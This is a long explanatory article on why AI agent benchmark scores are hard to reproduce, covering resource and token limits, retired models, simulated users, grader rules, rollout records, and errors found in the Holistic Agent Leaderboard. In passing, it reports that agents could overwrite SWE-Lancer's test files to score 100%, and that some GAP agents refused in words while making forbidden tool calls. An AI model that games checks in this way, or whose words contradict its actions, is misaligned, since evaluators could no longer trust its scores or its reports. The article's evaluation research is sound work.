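The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. This may be why Epoch AI, which discusses SWE-bench Verified at length, thinks the environment usually has little influence unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it has not tested other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time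 of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though they did not measure this.

Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, running the tasks with far more resources than they needed and then choosing limits on memory, processors and time that did not affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely or never reach. But an agent that takes seven hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes, so readers who care about speed also need the running times.

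Other limits still affect some results. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within the maximum length for a single output. The makers had not turned on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that it might have helped.

### Token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what happens when agents get many more tokens than usual. The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In both conditions the agent could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, but it learned whether each answer was correct in only one of them. Because a model can read only a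 limited amount of text at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a run's record with a summary written by the model whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget beyond what published evaluations typically allow. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget per attempt | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
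|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Token budgets matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains in the table are small. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An evaluator with a budget near the bottom of the typical range therefore loses much more than the table shows. The FrontierMath figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

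Readers often cannot tell which budget applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them and no time limit in 47. Limits in different units are also hard to compare. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limited the time per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and SWE-bench Pro limits the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the token budgets from their own runs. Under a time limit, the provider's speed also affects the result. In 15 minutes, a service that produces 50 tokens per second can generate at most 45,000 tokens, and one twice as fast can generate 90,000.

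A harness that logs token use can produce the scores for many budgets from one set of runs. Let s be 1 if an attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it does not, and let κ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. For N attempts, the score at a budget of t tokens is:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

This is the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens. If an evaluator publishes κ for every successful attempt, readers can compare two agents at any token budget that both tests covered. The calculation assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. That may be wrong for a scaffold like Epoch AI's, which keeps telling the agent how many tokens remain, because an agent with fewer left might hurry.

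The score also depends on how many answers the agent may submit. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. On SWE-bench Pro, this raised the success rate by 14.4 points over the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Most people who use an agent for real work have nobody to check each answer, so the 9.3-point gain is closer to what they would get.

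A small token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a test that keeps the same small budget for years will increasingly underestimate new models.

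### Models that disappear or change

An evaluator can archive the code and containers, but not a model that runs only on another company's servers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in a study that ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026 were no longer available on 17 August. Others can still recompute the results from the saved outputs, but nobody can rerun the study.

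Such losses are common. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of publication. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. The original GPT-5 is due for retirement in December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, which is enough time for a last rerun if somebody will pay for it.

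A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the provider has changed the model or the software that runs it. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. Few were confirmed. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to discuss details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

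Many services do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It finds prompts that produce different outputs when repeated, then checks whether the proportions of those outputs change over time. The researchers tried it on 131 services. An evaluator could run a similar check before and after an evaluation and publish both results, which would at least show whether the model had detectably changed in between.

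### Simulated users

In tau-bench, replacing the model that plays the customer can change the score as much as replacing the agent. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks from tau2-bench, a newer version. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the shop tasks alone. Each pairing attempted each task once, so chance explains some of the spread, but probably not most.

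Some simulated customers made the tasks easier by giving away information too early. One opened a telephone support conversation with a name and number that the agent was supposed to ask for. In successful conversations, agents averaged about one fewer tool call when the customer did this. The final score barely changed, so a reader who saw only the score would not notice that the agent had done less work.

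*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, includes a similar comparison. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. All four agents scored highest with Sonnet 5 in all three domains, though their ranking changed less than their scores. If the customer model is retired and the evaluator substitutes a newer one, old and new scores are not comparable, even if the harness code is unchanged.

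An open-weight model is a safer choice for this role because anyone can keep a copy. In Jain and Sandhu's test of seven models, the open model Gemma-31B followed all of its instructions in 84.5% of conversations. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did so in 86.4%, at about three times the cost. Another model judged the conversations, so the small difference is uncertain, but an evaluator would apparently lose little by using the open model.

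### Frozen copies of the web

Tests of web research have a similar problem, because pages change and search engines reorder their results. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, originally relied on live search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

To build the collection of pages, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 search for pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. The researchers also searched the web for parts of each question and added the results as distractions. They kept 830 questions and dropped the rest for reasons such as o3 finding no evidence, a page failing to download or the students being unable to confirm the answer. The remaining questions may therefore be somewhat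 easier than the original set.

Even with a frozen collection, scores depend heavily on the search program. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches meanings. The older o3 scored 63.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so it would appear to beat GPT-5 if the evaluator had given GPT-5 BM25. The search tool also showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5% of the questions, no document had the answer in those tokens.

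Later collections reduce some of these weaknesses. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses BrowseComp-Plus, a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, and ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million web documents. ClimbMix was not assembled around the questions, so searching it is more like searching the real web. None of these collections can show how an agent handles a page that loads slowly, requires a login or has just changed, so evaluators who care about that still need dated live tests.

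### What to release

For another team to rerun an agent evaluation, or to find out why its own score differs, the evaluator should publish:

- **Code version:** the commit hash of the harness and the scaffold, along with any local changes. Jain and Sandhu give the version and commit of tau2-bench and mention two patches of their own, which a rerun would also need.
- **Container image:** the hash of each task's image, and a copy that outsiders can download. McFadyen and colleagues stored theirs in a private registry.
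- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, including tool descriptions and the messages that the scaffold sends during a run.
- **Limits:** the maximum tokens, turns, time and submissions, the number of retries, the rule for shortening long records, and what happens when the agent reaches a limit.
- **Network access:** whether the agent could go online, which sites the harness blocked, and the version of any frozen collection and search program.
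- **Hardware:** the processors, the guaranteed memory, the hard limit, and how many tasks ran at once.
- **Model snapshot:** the exact version and settings of the agent's model and of any model that plays a user or judges the result. For an open model, this includes the hash of the weights and the software that served them.
- **Provider:** the company that served each model, the interface, and any intermediary such as OpenRouter.
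- **Dates:** when the first and last runs took place, so that others can check them against retirements, outages and suspected changes to the model.

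## Graders, reporting rules and saved rollouts

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves five, fails three, and crashes on the other two. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures and 62.5% if it leaves them out, although the rollouts are identical.

Either rule can be reasonable, depending on what caused the crash. A crash caused by a power cut is no evidence about the agent, so the evaluator can fairly exclude or repeat the run. But an agent that fills the container's memory with software packages, as some did in Anthropic's tests, has caused its own crash, and excluding that run raises its score. Readers can't judge which rule was appropriate unless the evaluator publishes the number of crashes and their causes.

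Excluding failed runs helps the agent with the most failed runs more than the others. Masters and colleagues compared two public SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same version of GPT-4o in different scaffolds. SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if a missing patch counts as a failure, and by 13.3 if only submitted patches count.

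### Failures that never appear beside the score

In April 2026 Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for evaluating or training models, including those of SWE-bench, tau-bench and the EleutherAI harness. None shows, next to the score, how many runs failed, hit an error or were skipped. Nine log such failures somewhere else, 31 drop them without a visible count, and 11 include them in the score. (These add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in two of its tests.) The sample was not random. Evaluators who use these programs can still count the failures by hand and report them.

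If a container times out while SWE-bench's tests are running, the official harness counts the task as a failure, judging by its code. SWE-agent removes a crashed task from its list of submissions, which makes the total smaller. PrimeIntellect's verifiers program may retry and record a pass.

When a language model is the grader, its reply may also not be in the expected format. FastChat, the code behind the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rankings, records an unreadable MT-Bench rating as −1 and leaves it out of the average. OpenAI's evals library gives an unreadable reply the lowest available score, which lowers the average. If a judge garbles its replies about one model more often than about another, the ranking can change, and readers could not tell why from the published averages.

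### One set of outputs, several scores

To measure how much such choices matter, Masters and colleagues took outputs that were already public and scored them again under different rules.

| Benchmark | What differed between the rules | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | How the code runs and extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the code extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
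| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing patch counts as a failure | 2.3 points of the gap between two agents |
| BrowseComp (web research) | A fixed rule or a judging model | 4.2 points |
| tau-bench | Comparing the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

The two tests with short answers changed least. On tau-bench, the choice of grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader that compares tool calls with a reference list can fail an agent that reached the right result with different calls, which tau-bench's own grader allows.

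MLE-Bench tests agents on past contests from the website Kaggle. The same submissions pass 34.2% of the time if a pass means beating the median competitor, and 13.3% of the time if it means winning a gold medal. Both definitions are reasonable, but a reader who sees 34.2% in one paper and 13.3% in another could easily think the second agent is much worse.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules in public software and reports. Of these, 22 concern task success, nine concern costs or token counts, and six concern timing. In one case, two ways of counting cached text gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request.

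The list of 37 discrepancies is weaker evidence than the rescoring experiment. By the paper's own classification, only five of them come from scoring the same output or request twice. One of those five is the 15.6-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, most of which remains when both agents are scored by the same rule. Another 13 compare separate runs or reports, so prompts and chance may also have contributed.

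### What a rollout card contains

Masters and colleagues proposed rollout cards in May 2026 as a standard way to publish the evidence behind a score. A card is a bundle of files with four kinds of content:

- **The rollout record** covers the task, the environment, every message and tool call with its result, the files the agent produced, the timing and the final status. A crash is an entry in this record, so a failed run does not simply vanish.
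- **The reporting rules** come with their code or version number and their settings.
- **A "drops manifest"** lists, for each score, which runs and fields the calculation used and which it left out.
- **Release notes** describe anything the publisher removed or restricted, for example for privacy or licensing reasons.

In the ten-run example, the manifest for the 62.5% score would list the two crashed runs as excluded. A reader who disagreed with the exclusion could count them as failures and get 50%.

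Researchers can also use the records to answer questions that the original evaluators did not ask. GAP, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests, had published separate labels for what each agent wrote and what it did with its tools. Masters and colleagues combined the two. Of 4,855 responses that would count as safe on their text alone, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had refused the request in words.

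A card does not stop an evaluator from choosing the most flattering measure or batch of runs, and its contents depend on what was saved. Masters and colleagues converted 21 public datasets into cards, but four contain only labels, submissions or partial logs rather than rollouts.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led by researchers at Princeton, provides the largest public test of how useful saved rollouts can be. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. A shared harness ran the agents on hundreds of virtual machines and logged every call to a model. The project released all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens.

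The rollouts are encrypted, but anyone can decrypt them with a public script by following the instructions on the leaderboard's page *TAU-bench Airline*. The encryption is probably meant to keep the tasks out of the text that web crawlers collect for training models.

Kapoor and colleagues describe several weaknesses of their own results. Most scores come from a single run, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. If a provider rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit and the scaffold does not report the error, the harness records a wrong answer. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed, though some of those failures would probably have happened anyway.

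The logs also showed a mistake that was not visible in the scores. One scaffold from tau-bench's official repository gives the model a few worked examples before it starts. When the researchers searched the rollouts with Docent, a tool that uses language models to look for patterns in logs, they found that these examples came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on the runs. HAL removed the results in December 2025.

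### The agent that was graded half the time

A larger error remained until an outsider used the same rollouts to check the leaderboard. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found four kinds of error in HAL and tau2-bench without running an agent or calling a model.

The main case concerns tau-bench's airline tasks, on which HAL had tested nine models in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling scaffold and HAL's own general-purpose Generalist. Liu looked at the 41 tasks (out of 50) whose reference solution reads or changes the database. On these, the Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points and did worse with eight of the nine models. This seemed to show that general-purpose agents do much worse than purpose-built ones on specialised work.

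Tau-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist agent often worked through the task, sent the customer one closing message and exited without calling such a tool. The customer usually did not answer that message with the stop marker, so the grader never ran.

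Suppose the Generalist correctly moves a customer to a later flight, writes that the change is done and exits. The database is now correct, but nothing compares it with the expected one. The harness stores a reward of 0, the same as for an agent that booked the wrong flight.

The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded conversations had a median of nine actions, far below the limit, so running out of steps does not explain the difference.

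Liu then graded the missing conversations. Because tau-bench's tools always give the same output for the same input, Liu needed only a fresh copy of the database, the agent's recorded tool calls and the benchmark's own grading function. The Generalist's accuracy across all its runs on these tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Tool-Calling's score barely changed, and the two agents, previously 13 points apart across the nine shared models, were now tied.

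The table shows five of the nine models. Tool-Calling's figures are also from after the regrading.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, but the gap is three points or less with five of those seven. Each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 conversations, so gaps that small could be due to chance.

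Most of the improvement comes from tasks in which the agent only has to look something up. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does little else. This is a weakness of tau-bench's rule, but Tool-Calling had benefited from it all along. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist improved from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 ungraded conversations in which the agent had made the required change itself, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

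To test the method, Liu also replayed conversations that the original grader had scored. The replayed result matched the original in 97% of cases for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the original grader had passed the agent and the replay failed it, so the corrected 43% is more likely to be too low than too high.

Liu's regrading cannot correct mistakes in the tasks themselves. According to HAL's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. HAL now offers a version without these faults, and its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives examples of them, such as answer keys that include cancellations the airline's policy does not allow the agent to make. The new figures also do not show that general-purpose scaffolds are as good as specialised ones on other benchmarks.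 Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold did better in 20 of 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks, which Liu did not regrade.

### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

Two more of the errors were in HAL's records of what agents spent and did. HAL's logging software can record one model call twice, once for the library the scaffold uses and once for the provider's own code beneath it, and HAL's cost calculation added both. The token count was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort in Tool-Calling at $149.98, when the real cost was $74.99.

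The error doubled the reported costs of some agents but not others, depending on the scaffold and provider, so cost comparisons between affected and unaffected agents were unfair.

The other error arose because tau-bench's grader works out the expected database by running the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds these actions to its log, and HAL saved the whole log as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. Anyone who trained a model on these records, or used them to study how agents behave, would have mistaken some of the reference solution's actions for the agent's.

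### When a new grader scores old rollouts

A grader can also change after the agent has finished. Tau2-bench has a command that rescores saved rollouts with newer grading code, which is meant to keep old and new results comparable. Liu tried the command on rollouts from three domains.

In banking, the makers had announced that a new release would change scores. Regrading the same rollouts moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth, so even a documented correction can change a ranking.

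A release had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks in the airline domain. The list of changes included the repairs but no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu regraded 800 old conversations, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. One model lost 7 points, another gained 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

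In telecom, the regrading command gave four files scores that were 59 to 82 points too low. The command uses the agent's name to determine whether the agent had worked without a simulated customer. These files came from an agent whose name differed slightly from the expected one, so the command rebuilt the environment without some of the tools that the agent had used. The replayed calls to those tools failed, and the command printed a warning for each one but carried on. A similar file with the expected name got its original score back, which confirms the cause.

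These cases show why a score should be reported with the grader's version as well as the model's. Liu recommends that every regrading include a list of the tasks whose results changed, and that the software stop if too many replayed calls fail. That check would have caught the telecom error immediately. Since version 2.0, tau2-bench has shown its older and newer results on separate tabs, with a warning that they are not comparable.

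### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and the leaderboard now carried notices dated 5 October. According to the notices, some costs count the same response twice, the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and users should remove the reference actions before treating a record as the agent's own work.

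As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived rollouts. The makers of tau-bench and tau2-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's correction for the telecom error was still waiting for approval. Someone who downloaded HAL's records in August would not see a notice posted on a website in October, so Liu suggests adding a file of known errors to the archive itself.

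Liu's audit also needed a correction, which Liu published in November. The first version missed 73 conversations in which the grader had run, because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and in these they were in the middle. Since the records were public, others could have found that mistake as well.

### What rerunning would have missed

If another team had rerun HAL's evaluation with the same code, the grader would again have skipped about half of the Generalist's conversations. The team would have paid for every model call, probably got a score near 30%, and reported that it had reproduced the result. Liu's check cost almost nothing by comparison. It found the error because the rollouts recorded the agent's actions as well as the harness's results.

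Regrading worked for the Generalist's conversations because the agent had already finished its work. But if a run stopped because the provider rejected a request, there is no finished work to grade, and only a new run can show whether the agent would have succeeded.

It therefore makes sense to check the saved rollouts before paying for a rerun. Reporting how often each scaffold was graded can help readers decide which rollouts to check. If HAL had published "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" for the Generalist, readers would have known not to compare its accuracy with that of a scaffold graded 98% of the time.

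### The costs of releasing rollouts

Storing rollouts is rarely the main obstacle. In the cards that Masters and colleagues released, 1,980 tau-bench runs take up 180 megabytes, or about 91 kilobytes each. Runs with several cooperating agents can be much larger, at about 4 megabytes each in one dataset. Reading the runs is harder than storing them. Nobody can read 2.5 billion tokens, so researchers rely on tools like Docent and check a sample of what the tools flag.

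Privacy is a more serious problem for some evaluations. Tau-bench's customers are fictional, but an agent tested on a company's real emails would leave names, contracts and perhaps passwords in its rollouts. The evaluator can remove these and say so on the card, but outsiders then can't recompute the score if the grader needs the removed text.

Published rollouts also reveal the test, because they contain the task text and, when the agent succeeds, a worked solution. Many of HAL's airline records included the reference solution even when the agent had failed. An evaluator with a held-out set cannot publish full rollouts without revealing its tasks.

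Such an evaluator can still publish per-task results under neutral labels, along with each run's outcome (solved, failed, crashed or never graded), the grader's version, the tokens used and the cost. Readers could then calculate the ten-run score with or without the crashes, and would notice if half the runs had never been graded. They could not regrade those runs themselves, so they would have to ask the evaluator either to do it or to give a trusted outsider access to the full records.

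## What evaluators are asked to publish and what they do publish

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. One report used the benchmark's official scaffold, whose version labels had since changed, and the other used its own. After reading both reports and the SWE-bench code, they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

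Neither report broke a rule. A conference can reject a paper that omits its code, and a leaderboard can refuse an entry, but neither can set requirements for a score that a company announces on its own website. Researchers have written several voluntary standards that would cover such announcements.

### Conferences

Every paper submitted to NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must include a completed 16-question checklist, and those without it are rejected before review. One question is whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results. Authors don't have to release code, but they must provide "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a closed model, giving registered users access can be enough.

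Authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it in a sentence or two. NeurIPS gives the example of leaving out error bars because computing them would take too much processing power, a reason many agent evaluators could also give. A "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper, but according to the template, reviewers will view it unfavorably on the question about reproducing the results.

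Authors should also state whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed experiments, used more compute than the experiments in the paper. An evaluator who ran five batches and published the best would at least have to disclose that there were more runs. None of the 16 questions covers random seeds or saved rollouts.

NeurIPS has stricter rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, where a new agent benchmark would normally go. The call for papers requires code at submission if the main contribution is something that others will run, such as a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment or a data generator. Reviewers must be able to get the code without asking the authors, and the conference can reject a paper without review if they can't. Papers that only analyse results do not need code if they describe their methods well enough. Code and data for all accepted papers must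 be public by the deadline for the final version.

The NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers are less strict. They normally require code for evaluation tools, but for papers on benchmark design, code is only "strongly encouraged", and reviewers can accept a convincing reason for leaving it out. A new benchmark suite fits both descriptions, so two reviewers could disagree about whether it must include code.

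According to the track's NeurIPS FAQ, authors can keep a private test set as long as they describe it and the public tasks are the paper's main contribution. They may put data behind a login only if the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records. A benchmark maker worried about contamination therefore has to split the tasks into public and private sets rather than restrict access to all of them.

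Datasets also need a standard machine-readable description, but the NeurIPS hosting guidelines exempt executable environments. Many agent benchmarks consist at least partly of such environments.

The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook sets a requirement that is in practice close to the checklist's, though it sounds stricter. Every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results, and a paper that violates the code of ethics can lose its publication status, but a description of the source code can count as enough information.

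In 2026 NeurIPS also added an official track for studies that try to reproduce earlier results (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). Even in that track, it only "strongly recommends" sharing code.

Another conference, MLSys, has a separate committee that checks whether the files behind accepted papers support the results, and awards badges under ACM's policy. Authors have to state what hardware the check needs, how to run it and what result to expect. Because the papers have already been accepted, one that fails the check presumably stays accepted but gets no badge.

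### Leaderboards

A leaderboard operator can ask for more than a conference can, because the operator deals with each score separately. SWE-bench's leaderboard, for instance, already publishes results for each task.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that operators also collect a manifest, a short file of settings, with every entry. It would contain:

- the version of the benchmark and the grader, and the number of tasks
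- the scaffold's version, the tools, the step limit, and hashes of the system prompt and the container image
- the model, its sampling settings, the random seed if there is one, the number of attempts per task and the date of the run
- the tokens, time and money used
- the number of failures of each kind, such as refusals, time-outs and wrong results

The leaderboard operator would check the file automatically and show next to each score which parts the submitter had filled in. One operator could start doing this right away, without running a model or waiting for other operators to agree.

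They have released the file format, a 90-line checking program, and small additions that make two open-source agent programs write the manifest after each run. The checker detects a missing field or a word in place of a number, but it would accept a temperature of 999 and cannot verify whether the entries are true.

A manifest also wouldn't have exposed the Generalist's ungraded conversations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because it would probably have listed them as ordinary wrong results. Finding such errors requires the rollouts themselves, which Masters and colleagues' rollout cards include.

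### Standards from researchers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 widely used benchmarks and presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether solving a task requires the ability in question, whether the grader's verdicts are correct, and what the benchmark's makers report. The 13 items on reporting include public tasks, a public harness, protection against contamination, statistical significance, and the score of a trivial agent.

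They then assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, in the grading of seven, and in the reporting of all ten. Some of the flaws changed scores by up to 100% in relative terms. On tau-bench's airline tasks, an agent that replies with nothing passes 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on GPT-4o, because the correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. On OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, websites had changed since the benchmark's release and broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on that part by 28 points.

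All ten of these benchmarks had public tasks, and all but one had a public harness, so lack of openness was not their main problem. The checklist includes some items that help with reruns, such as stating tool versions and freezing the environment at release, but none of its reporting items covers random seeds or rollouts.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks. In its comparison of standards, *Evaluation Cards* rates STREAM's coverage of reporting as partial and lists no STREAM format for data from individual runs.

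*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a format and a public collection of results that use it. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual outputs, including an agent's tool calls. Very few fields are compulsory, because stricter requirements would exclude most existing results. Unknown settings are marked as missing rather than filled in with defaults.

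The collection keeps conflicting results side by side. LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, for instance, are both valid records, each with its harness.

The optional file is more useful than the scores for finding out why a rerun failed, because the scores alone show only that the results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared each answer with the official records from Stanford's HELM. On one test, the two sets had no examples in common because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score.

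The table compares what these standards cover.

| | Tasks | Random seeds | Code | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS evaluations track | Public, apart from a private test set | No specific rule | Compulsory for most new benchmarks and tools | No specific rule |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Public | No reporting item | Public harness | No reporting item |
| *Every Eval Ever* | Name and source of the benchmark | Optional at most | Some details, mostly optional | Optional |
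| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest | Version, subset and number | Yes, if the model accepts one | Versions and hashes | Counts of failures only |

Only the manifest has a place for the seed, and none of the four makes rollouts compulsory.

### Governments

Batzner and colleagues read the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, as requiring reproducible risk assessments, and argue that current evaluation software and reports lack the basic standardisation needed for them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations.

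### The audit of twelve papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 benchmark papers on how much they disclose. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced older, static ones such as MMLU. The researchers gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five kinds of information and averaged the marks.

| Information | Agent benchmarks (8 papers) | Static benchmarks (4 papers) |
|---|---|---|
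| Version of the benchmark, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, scaffold and container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it includes a table of how often agents failed in each way. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20 each.

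No agent paper got full marks for its harness, mainly because none identified its container image by a hash. Several gave a tag, a name such as "latest" that the maintainers can attach to a different image at any time. Someone who follows OSWorld's instructions a year from now may get different software without noticing.

This was a pilot study in which one auditor scored each paper once, and some of the marks look inconsistent. SWE-bench and AgentBench both report the decoding method and that the model had one attempt per task, and neither names the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got half marks for its settings and AgentBench got full marks. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because it reports the computing used for training. SWE-bench also reports training time but got zero for cost. If MBPP had got zero too, the average for static benchmarks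 would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.59.

The auditor also judged two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-Bench, only from their abstracts and code repositories, because the web versions failed to load. Both papers scored zero for reporting costs and failures, but they may have reported them in text the auditor didn't see.

The harness category, which static benchmarks don't have, doesn't explain why agent papers score lower, though Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it partly does. In their own figures, agent papers scored higher on the harness than their average across categories, so removing it would lower their mean slightly, to 0.36. The gap comes from cost, benchmark version, and failure counts.

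The difference between 0.38 and 0.66 is only a rough indication, because there are so few papers and the marks are so uncertain. The result for container images is more reliable, because checking whether a paper or its repository gives a hash takes little judgement. Missing hashes are also the easiest gap to close, since the container software computes them anyway.

### What is missing from published results

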